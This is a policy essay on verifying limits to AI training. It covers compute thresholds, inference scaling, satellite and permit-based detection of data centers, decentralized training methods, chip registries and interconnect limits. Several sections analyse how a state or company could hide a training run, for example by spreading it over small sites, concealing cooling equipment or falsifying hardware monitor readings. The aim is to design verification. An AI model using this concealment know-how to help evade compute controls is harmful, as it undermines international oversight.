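The shift became obvious in 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, AI companies had reportedly stopped seeing enough benefit from larger pre-training runs, and many people found OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointing. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training alone. It adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training, which suggests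 larger pre-training runs may return.

A well-written compute threshold includes reinforcement learning. California's law counts it, and Ord says that the EU's threshold also covers inference used during training. But reinforcement learning makes total training compute a less reliable guide to what a model can do, because two runs of equal size can produce models of very different ability. Ord reports that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, roughly as much as on pre-training, without a clear improvement in performance. If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI gained a great deal from the same kind of training.

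Inference after training is a bigger problem, because training thresholds don't count it. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. In his example, which is near the middle of that range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. At the low end of the range, the same increase in inference would match only about 80 times more training, or slightly less than 10^26 FLOP. With current methods, performance also tends to reach a plateau that more compute cannot overcome, although developers keep finding ways to raise it.

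Extra inference helps a violator who needs a few hundred answers more than one who needs a million. As a rough example, suppose a model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 10^24 FLOP, normally writes 1,000 tokens (word fragments) to answer a question. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. With 10,000 times more inference, it takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about an hour and a half on one H100. Someone who needs help with a few hundred steps in making a weapon could easily get enough compute. A government that wanted a million such answers would need 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as the original training run, and would have to hide the chips that supplied it.

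A fixed stock of chips can also run more AI agents each year. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run these agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

The law only partly accounts for inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act, a revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none imposes a duty tied to inference. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does require developers to consider inference when they assess a model's risks, as Ord notes, but only after the rules apply to that model.

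Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models trained further to use large amounts of inference. Regulators could also rely more on tests of what a model can do when it has plenty of compute. He thinks they should keep compute thresholds because the most capable models will probably still need the most training and also benefit from extra inference.

These changes would work better with a company that cooperates with its regulator than with a rival government. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Commercial providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them, but he rated none as adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself. Capability tests have a similar limit, since the United States can test only the Chinese models that China declares or American intelligence finds.

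## Why the largest training runs become more visible and fixed-size runs less so

As training gets cheaper, small developers can reach capabilities that only the richest companies could reach a few years before. The richest companies can use the same improvements to reach capabilities that no one has reached. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. The largest training runs therefore occupy bigger and bigger sites, which are easier to find, while training a model to a fixed level of capability takes smaller and smaller ones.

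### The access effect and the performance effect

The model has two steps. Money buys computing power, and computing power produces performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

f_h reflects price-performance and f_a reflects algorithmic efficiency. As both improve over time, a given level of performance requires less investment (the access effect), and a given investment yields more performance (the performance effect).

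Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large AI company, a medium-sized developer and an individual, each spending a constant amount. At first, none of them can train a model with a dangerous Capability X. As efficiency improves, the company can do so first, then the medium-sized developer, and finally the individual. By then the company has advanced further and may have found a Capability Y that the others cannot reach.

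They argue that most dangerous capabilities will therefore appear first in models trained by the companies that invest the most. Those companies could test for these capabilities, warn governments and use their stronger models to build defenses. In cybersecurity, for example, a leading model could find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. On this view, overseeing a few large developers deals with the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

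### How much time the leaders' head start gives

The length of that time depends on how far ahead the leaders are. If a leader has g times as much compute as a follower, the follower's compute stays constant, and the compute a capability needs falls by a factor of a each year, the follower catches up after

head start in years = log(g) ÷ log(a)

According to Epoch AI, the largest AI site by computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in China had about 130,000 in January 2026, according to Epoch's data on record-holding sites. The table compares Colossus 2 with two followers, one the size of Zhangbei and one with 10,000 H100-equivalents. It uses the three efficiency rates from the previous section and the median rate of 16× a year that MIRI found for developers catching up with an existing capability.

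| Follower's compute (H100-equivalents) | 1.5× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 5.3 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| 10,000 | 11.6 years | 4.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |

Followers will catch up sooner if they add chips and later if leaders keep their methods secret. Two years is little time to prepare for a rival state, because Harack and colleagues expect the equipment for verifying data-center computation to take five years of serious effort.

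Conditions in 2026 support part of the argument. Computing capacity at the largest site has been growing about 3.3× a year, much faster than price-performance, so the leaders are spending more each year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a rough cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, which puts a site like Colossus 2 at about $36 billion, more than all but a few organizations can pay.

But a developer with less compute can reach the same capability almost as soon, as Anthropic did when it matched Grok 3. A government that wanted early warning would have to watch all the leading developers, not only the owner of the biggest site.

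Some dangers may not require a large model. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Stronger models may not help defenders much here, since even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A leading developer also loses its head start if it publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them.

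An agreement can also shorten the leaders' head start. Pilz and colleagues note that when an application has a performance ceiling, small developers gradually catch up with leaders who have reached it. A ban on training above a certain size would have a similar effect, because it would hold the leaders back while efficiency gains kept helping everyone below the limit. Pilz and colleagues warn that during a long pause, more and more actors would become able to train the dangerous models. The imagined US-China agreement avoids this problem because it only requires declarations, but it does nothing to stop the leaders from reaching Capability Y.

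### How large the biggest sites have become

In August 2024 the largest AI data center had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The record has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI, though growth could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. If satellites can reliably detect sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the largest site has grown from 8 times the detection limit to about 110 times in a little over two years.

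The largest AI data center by power in November 2026 was Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average electricity use of San Diego. Colossus 2, which led the September ranking, was second at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was third at about 824. Microsoft plans to reach about 2,263 megawatts at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028.

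There are also many more large sites than before. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centers whose computing hardware can draw 15.1 gigawatts in total. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses above 100 megawatts that developers have announced since early 2021, though not all will be built.

Epoch AI expects no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when projects with more than three times its capacity should start to open.

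### What satellite images, permits and grid data reveal

Analysts usually start with a news report, a company announcement or a rumor. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center the group had identified in Indiana.

Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment also gives away the size of the site, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and calculate

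power for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in the building's permit gives almost exactly the same figure. Analysts can then estimate the number of chips from the chip models the company was buying at the time.

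The estimates are rough. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once mistook the cooling equipment at Fairwater for a different type and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the estimate for a Huawei site at Horinger from 184 to 170 megawatts. Errors of this size matter little for finding a site but could matter a lot to a government checking a declared number of chips.

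Permits add detail that images cannot show. American data centers usually need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. But these records can be hard to find. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that the United States has no public list of planned data centers and that companies often apply through obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. In other countries, analysts may find no permits online.

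Grid operators sometimes report large new customers, but these reports may become less useful. According to Uptime Intelligence, the developers of the largest proposed campuses intend to generate their own electricity off the grid. Those sites would not appear in the grid operator's records, but satellites can still detect their gas turbines, which also need an air-quality permit in the United States.

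These methods work best before a site opens. Builders clear land and put up roofs months or years before the last chips arrive, and free satellite images are taken often enough to show each stage. A government watching a rival could spot a gigawatt site early enough to ask about it before it opens.

Epoch AI's data covers a growing share of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated that share at 26% at the end of March 2026 and 46% by early December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79% for the later estimate. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and on those that opened in 2024 or later.

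Finding a site is not enough to verify a training run. AI companies often keep their rental deals secret, so analysts may not know who is using the chips. The owner may also divide a large site among many customers and tasks.

Today's big sites are visible partly because their owners have little reason to hide them. Scher and Thiergart expect this to change under a treaty that bans large runs. Without restrictions, developers will probably train in a few large data centers, but violators of a ban would work covertly and might spread a run over several smaller sites. The growth of commercial data centers therefore makes it easier to check what companies do openly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a government could hide a run.

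### What a smaller site looks like from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten asked what would distinguish a computing site from its surroundings at 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, assuming nobody was trying to hide it. They also judged how well each detection method would work at 100,000. The first row of the table adds examples of comparable sites from their analysis and Epoch AI's data.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | What else looks similar |
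|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Long rows of cooling towers or chillers | Other large data centers, the biggest cryptocurrency mines, heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, cryptocurrency mines, factories, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
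| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers and millions of ordinary businesses |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but its cooling towers look out of place there because such towers normally serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings.

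At 1,000, the owner can use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. These chillers are common on ordinary buildings, so they attract no attention. At 100, all the equipment fits in a 12-meter shipping container cooled by the kind of unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Electricity records become less useful at the same rate. Data centers draw nearly constant power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges also run around the clock. Even a steady 10-megawatt load does not prove that a building contains AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with similarly steady demand.

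Combining overhead images with electricity records helps, because a small building that looks normal from above is still suspicious if its electricity bill is unusually large. But a foreign government can see those records only if the utility cooperates or a spy obtains them.

Cooling equipment may be a less reliable sign than this analysis implies. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. The buildings at Abilene are far larger than 10 megawatts and use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. A violator could presumably use the same chillers to make a 10-megawatt building look more like a hotel or hospital.

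### The evidence for a 10-megawatt limit

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single open project. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that identifies data centers in satellite data. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

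This shows that researchers using open sources can detect sites above 10 megawatts, but it doesn't show that smaller ones are undetectable. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence that small sites in general escape detection, because a program that finds half of them would still miss all four one time in sixteen.

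The program needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that it wrongly flags one in a thousand buildings in a country with a million candidates. Investigators would have to check a thousand false alarms to find one hidden site. The number of false alarms would rise quickly below 10 megawatts, where many more buildings look alike.

Intelligence agencies may do considerably better than open researchers because they have informants, intercepted communications and better images. Nobody outside the agencies can say how small a site they can find. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that network traffic would reveal much, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals could help confirm a suspected site, even an underground one, but someone has to place them nearby.

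Deliberate hiding weakens all these methods. A state can generate its own power, disconnect the site from outside networks, dampen vibrations and ban foreign overflights. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that under active concealment nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100-equivalents, which is within that range, so a verifier who relies on satellites to find such a run today is assuming that the other side is not very good at hiding.

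For smaller sites, verifiers would have to depend more on human sources and inspections. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* relies on locating nearly all existing chips when an agreement begins, protecting whistleblowers, and letting each government demand inspections of suspicious sites.

### More efficient chips raise the limit

The number of H100-equivalents that fit within the 10-megawatt limit depends on the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts of the same hardware would provide nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects that Google's Omaha site will need only 0.44 kilowatts by late 2028, and at that rate 10 megawatts would provide about 23,000.

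If satellites still miss every site below 10 megawatts in two years, a site just under that limit could therefore hold about twice as much computing power as it could today. Measured in computing power, the smallest detectable site may grow unless detection methods improve faster than chips, contrary to the assumption in the closing-window formula that it shrinks.

For now, China's own chips have the opposite effect. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It draws about 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would provide fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. A Chinese program limited to Huawei's current chips would therefore need a larger and more conspicuous site than an American program would for the same run.

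### When a fixed-capability run drops out of sight

The next table shows how long it would take before a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP could be trained in 100 days on fewer than 10,000, 1,000 or 100 H100-equivalents.

| Run needs fewer than | Efficiency grows 1.5× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 2.6 years | 1.0 year | 7 months |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 8.3 years | 3.1 years | 1.9 years |
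| 100 H100-equivalents | 14 years | 5.2 years | 3.2 years |

In the middle case, open satellite analysis could become unreliable after about a year, and within about three years the site would look like an ordinary commercial building. At the slowest rate, a violator would still need air-cooled chillers and about a megawatt of power eight years from now. Better intelligence could delay any of these dates, and concealment could bring them forward.

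A violator who stretched the 10^26 FLOP run to about 290 days would need only 10,000 H100s today, which is already at the detection limit. In the middle case, the same 290-day run would need fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents just over two years from now. But a longer run gives informants and inspectors more time to discover it, and the finished model will be further behind the frontier.

### Whether to keep, raise or lower the threshold

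These trends leave governments without a good place to set a compute threshold. Suppose the imagined agreement starts at 10^26 FLOP and algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year. The table shows the result after three years if governments keep the threshold fixed, raise it 3.3× a year to keep up with the largest site, or cut it to a third each year to keep up with better algorithms. The last column gives the size of run needed today to match the best model trained just below the threshold.

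| Policy | Threshold after three years | H100-equivalents for a 100-day run at the threshold | Today's equivalent of the largest unreported run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10^26 | 29,000 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Raise | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1,000,000 | 9.7 × 10^28 |
| Lower | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 10^26 |

If the threshold stayed the same, the agreement would cover less of the danger each year. After three years, without telling anyone, a developer could legally train a model that would take 27 times the threshold amount of computation to train today. More companies would also have to report, as Ball warned, because the same number of operations would cost only about 30% as much.

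Raising the threshold keeps the list of developers short and their sites easy to see, but unreported runs could produce models far more capable than those the agreement originally covered.

Only lowering the threshold keeps the same dangerous capabilities covered. But verifiers would then have to find sites of about 1,100 H100-equivalents, a size at which satellites no longer help much, and deal with many more owners.

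Governments could set two thresholds for different purposes. A high threshold that rises with the frontier could determine which runs need advance declaration and close inspection. A lower threshold that falls as algorithms improve could apply to registered chips, which verifiers can check without first having to find the building that houses them. Verifiers could then enforce the lower threshold at registered sites even after satellites could no longer find hidden ones. The remaining risk would come from unregistered chips.

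Some dangers will outlast even that arrangement. For when a small group can train a model that helps design a pathogen, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling the other things the group would need, for example by regulating laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The time to put those controls in place is while only large, visible sites can train such a model.

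## Training spread across many sites

A training run that needs 29,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide in one building, but its owner might divide it among many smaller sites. Until a few years ago this was impractical, because the chips had to exchange huge amounts of data every few seconds. Newer methods reduce that traffic so much that ordinary internet connections can carry it.

### Why training needed one tightly connected cluster

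A large run trains many copies of the model at once. Each copy processes a different part of the data and works out how every parameter should change. The copies then average these proposed changes, called gradients, so that all of them start the next step with the same parameters. No copy can continue until the slowest has finished. The exchange takes

seconds = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed in bits per second

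The factor of 2 is there because each copy both sends and receives. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies the formula to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. One exchange would take about eight days, and the run's 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years. Links inside a data center are roughly a thousand times faster than ordinary internet connections, according to *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026).

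### From DiLoCo to Decoupled DiLoCo

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each site starts with the same model and trains its own copy for H steps without contacting the others. The sites then calculate how far their parameters have moved and average the results:

average movement = (1 ÷ M) × sum over all M sites of (parameters H steps ago − parameters now)

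The system uses this average to update the shared model, and every site starts again from the new version. With H = 500, the sites communicate 500 times less often, and the developers found that performance fell only slightly. Compression reduces the traffic further. Sites can send each number in 4 bits instead of 32, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some computation. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times the FLOP to match a run in one cluster.

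The original DiLoCo sent all parameters at once and made every site wait for the slowest. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends them in pieces while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, also removes the waiting. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. If a site fails, the others keep training, and the failed site can rejoin later.

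*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In simulations with eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for the conventional method. It can also combine older and newer chips in one training run.

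The evidence comes from fairly small models. For example, in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. It averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for conventional training. The run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one three-thousandth of 10^26. The team found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, which is encouraging for larger runs, but only trying one would confirm that the trend holds.

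### How far decentralized runs are from the frontier

Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens using hardware pooled from independent owners over the internet (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). It is the largest well-documented run of this kind. At six operations per parameter for each token, the training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which 140 H100s could perform in 100 days.

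At least 70 participants took part, up to 20 at a time. Each needed a data center server with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds. The updates were compressed more than 146-fold, which kept the exchanges short enough that the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. A program called a validator tested whether the updates improved the model and selected which ones to use.

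The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. The result is respectable for the method, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the model is far behind current ones.

Lidin and colleagues call their run the largest of its kind. A rival company, 0G Labs (2026), claims in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, but parameter counts alone are not enough to tell which run used more compute. Runs on home computers are smaller. According to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article that favors decentralized training, Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June on thousands of chips of different types, some in gaming machines.

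Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. In December 2025 they were still about 1,000 times smaller than the run behind xAI's Grok 4. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up after

log(1,000) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half. But recent growth looks slower. INTELLECT-1, an earlier decentralized run, used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in late 2024. Covenant-72B used eight times as much some 16 months later, a growth rate of about fivefold per year. At that rate, decentralized training would never catch up with the frontier.

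Training spread across many sites could still reach a fixed treaty threshold fairly soon. The table shows how long that would take, counting from March 2026, when Lidin and colleagues published their results. The last row shows what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days if its owner used the whole site for one run.

| Size of run | Multiple of Covenant-72B | Growth of 20× a year | Growth of 5× a year |
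|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues' ban) | 2 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 21 | 1.0 year | 1.9 years |
| 10^26 FLOP (imagined US-China agreement) | 210 | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP (Colossus 2) | 7,900 | 3.0 years | 5.6 years |

Whether growth continues depends mainly on how many chips people will contribute. Epoch AI looks at two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's hardware is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy an AI site capable of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A 100-day run on a network the size of Folding@home would pass the EU threshold but fall short of 10^26 FLOP.

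Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that the current pace of growth could last three to six years. These figures don't fit together well, since at the current pace of 20-fold a year, runs would grow that much in one to three years. Epoch also concludes, more reliably, that decentralized developers are unlikely to match the frontier this decade, because companies that can afford frontier runs can also afford more efficient data centers.

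### Large linked sites and small scattered ones

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that policy debates often confuse two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several distant sites. In decentralized training, many independent owners contribute hardware, ideally with nobody in charge.

AI companies link their own sites mainly because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. A company that wanted 10 gigawatts could build ten one-gigawatt sites, each still 100 times the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. A verifier could therefore find the sites but could not judge the size of a training run from any one of them. Under the imagined US-China agreement, a declaration would have to name every site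 used in a run, and inspectors would need to ask what the connections between sites carry.

With decentralized training, there may be no one who can order a run to stop. Kryś and colleagues point out that a true peer-to-peer network would have no obvious person to hold accountable and no off-switch, although no network was fully peer-to-peer when they wrote. Covenant-72B depended on its validator and on storage from Cloudflare, a large American internet company, so a government could have intervened there. Projects like this also recruit in public, which makes them easy to discover.

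A more serious problem for a treaty is a government or company that secretly owns chips at many small sites and coordinates them itself. Agreements usually exempt small clusters on the assumption that they are harmless. In simulations for the MIRI study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found that a state or company could exceed current compute thresholds with scattered hardware, at a cost that rises steeply with scale.

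### Registries, memory limits, whistleblowers and inspections

Rahman compares several possible responses. The ratings below are his judgments, not measurements.

| Response | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration limit based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
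| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

He advises against capping internet speeds, which would be an extreme burden on the public, and against monitoring internet traffic, which he expects to have very little effect.

A chip registry works better against scattered training than against a single hidden cluster, because the scattered run needs more chips. If the run of 29,000 H100-equivalents lost as much efficiency as Epoch AI reports for eight sites, it would need about 44,000, and the violator would have to keep all of them off the registry. If registered chips also had to confirm their locations, a large number suddenly failing to respond would itself be a warning.

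Existing hardware is the weak point because engineers cannot add location checks to many older chips. Rahman notes that training methods increasingly let old and new chips work together, so a registry that covered only new production would miss part of a training run that used both. MIRI's plan therefore depends on the initial search for existing chips.

Scher and colleagues originally proposed limiting unmonitored clusters to the computing speed of 16 H100s. In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Owners would have to register any cluster that exceeded either limit.

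Memory matters because, in the simplest form of low-communication training, every site holds a complete copy of the model. With less memory per site, the violator must either train a smaller model, which makes poor use of a large amount of compute, or split each copy among several sites, which brings back much of the traffic that these methods avoid. Rahman estimates that, under the limit, training an equally good model would take about five times as many sites and cost roughly 50% more. MIRI wrote in an earlier post that the cost would nearly double. Most legitimate users would not notice the limit, since a standard eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes.

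A fixed memory limit, like a fixed compute threshold, will probably become less effective over time, because better methods may let smaller models reach the same capability, and smaller models fit into smaller clusters.

Whistleblowers become more useful when a run has many sites, because hundreds of sites need many people to buy, install and repair the equipment. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting the operation, a team of 20 has an 82% chance of keeping it secret, while a team of 500 has less than a 1% chance.

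Rewards could raise the chance that someone reports a violation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman proposes extending the idea to unauthorized training.

This would be much harder to do against a foreign government. An American reward program cannot easily reach or protect a technician in a Chinese state project. If fear of punishment lowered each person's chance of reporting to 0.01%, even the team of 500 would have a 95% chance of keeping its secret.

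The United States and Russia set a precedent for short-notice inspections when they visited each other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year. Finding one site of a scattered training run may produce evidence that leads to the others. But with newer training methods, a run can continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation. To identify those sites, investigators could search financial records, as they do in money-laundering cases, for unusual chip purchases. This works better against private companies in market economies than against a state that controls its own records.

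None of these measures would reliably stop a determined state by itself, but together they force it to acquire more chips, open more sites and employ more people. Each of these gives foreign intelligence agencies another chance to detect the training.

### Limiting the connections between chips

Verifiers also need to check that registered chips are not training a forbidden model. One way is to set an interconnect limit, which caps the data that groups of chips can exchange. Copies of a model must constantly exchange updates during training, but they need to exchange little data when answering users' questions. Under the cap, a company could therefore still serve customers but could not efficiently combine its chips for a large training run.

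In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 needs roughly 10^11 bytes per second between groups of chips, while inference needs about 10^6, or 100,000 times less. Under MIRI's supervision, they tested interconnect limits on two servers with two chips each.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Conventional training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
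| DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

An alarm set at one megabyte per second caught training both with and without DiLoCo. DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still easy to tell apart from inference traffic. Loading a model onto the chips also set off the alarm, so a real system would need an exception for that.

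The approach is cheap and does not require a company to reveal what its chips are working on. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install simple monitors within a few weeks. But their prototype runs on the inspected company's own hardware, so the company could easily falsify the readings. An agreement between rival governments would need the limit to be built into equipment that the owner cannot alter.

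Better training methods may also narrow the gap between training and inference that the limit relies on. The DiLoCo test did not include the compression that Covenant-72B used. Covenant's participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, which together reduced traffic by a factor of a few thousand. If the same methods worked for a model like DeepSeek-R1, the gap would shrink from 100,000-fold to a few dozen-fold. A well-chosen limit could still separate training from inference, but further improvements might close the gap.

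Reinforcement learning is a problem even without such improvements. Most of its computation is a model attempting tasks, which produces the same light traffic as ordinary inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether a developer could gain dangerous capabilities this way while staying under the limit. They also did not test training that fits inside a single group of chips, which an interconnect limit cannot prevent. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, more training runs will fit inside one group, so verifiers would have to make the groups smaller or directly check what the chips compute.

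## The spread of advanced chip manufacturing

Interconnect limits only help with chips that a verifier knows about. Verifiers can use a registry to track new chips as long as few companies can make them. That was still largely the case in late 2026, but China is building its own supply chain, and it would have to admit foreign inspectors for them to count the chips made there.

### Why few suppliers make chips countable

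An AI chip passes through several companies. A designer such as Nvidia plans the circuits. A factory, or fab, prints them onto silicon wafers, using ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines for the finest details. A memory company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough for training. A packaging plant then joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC makes most advanced processors and also dominates the packaging method that the best AI chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale.

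With so few suppliers, a verifier can check one company's records against another's. For example, every chip of a given design needs the same number of memory stacks, so

largest possible number of chips = memory stacks delivered ÷ stacks per chip

The H100 uses five memory stacks. If memory makers delivered 500,000 stacks for H100s but the packaging plant registered only 90,000 chips, inspectors would ask what happened to the other 50,000 stacks, enough for 10,000 more chips. A cheater would have to falsify the records of at least two companies, often in different countries, to hide those chips. If tracking failed altogether, governments could still halt production, because only a handful of plants would have to stop.

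### Where a chip could enter the registry

Verifiers could count chips at five points between the fab and the data center:

1. When a wafer enters the fab. About 60 of the largest AI processors fit on one wafer, so the number of wafers sets an upper limit on the number of chips.
2. When the fab tests the finished wafer. Some processors never work, and engineers call the share that do the yield. Each working processor could get an identity number here.
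3. When the packaging plant adds the memory. The chip is now a usable product, and inspectors can compare its number with the memory records. The manufacturer could also set up the chip's security features at this stage.
4. When another company builds the chip into a server.
5. When the server arrives at a data center, where an inspector or a location check confirms that it went to the listed address.

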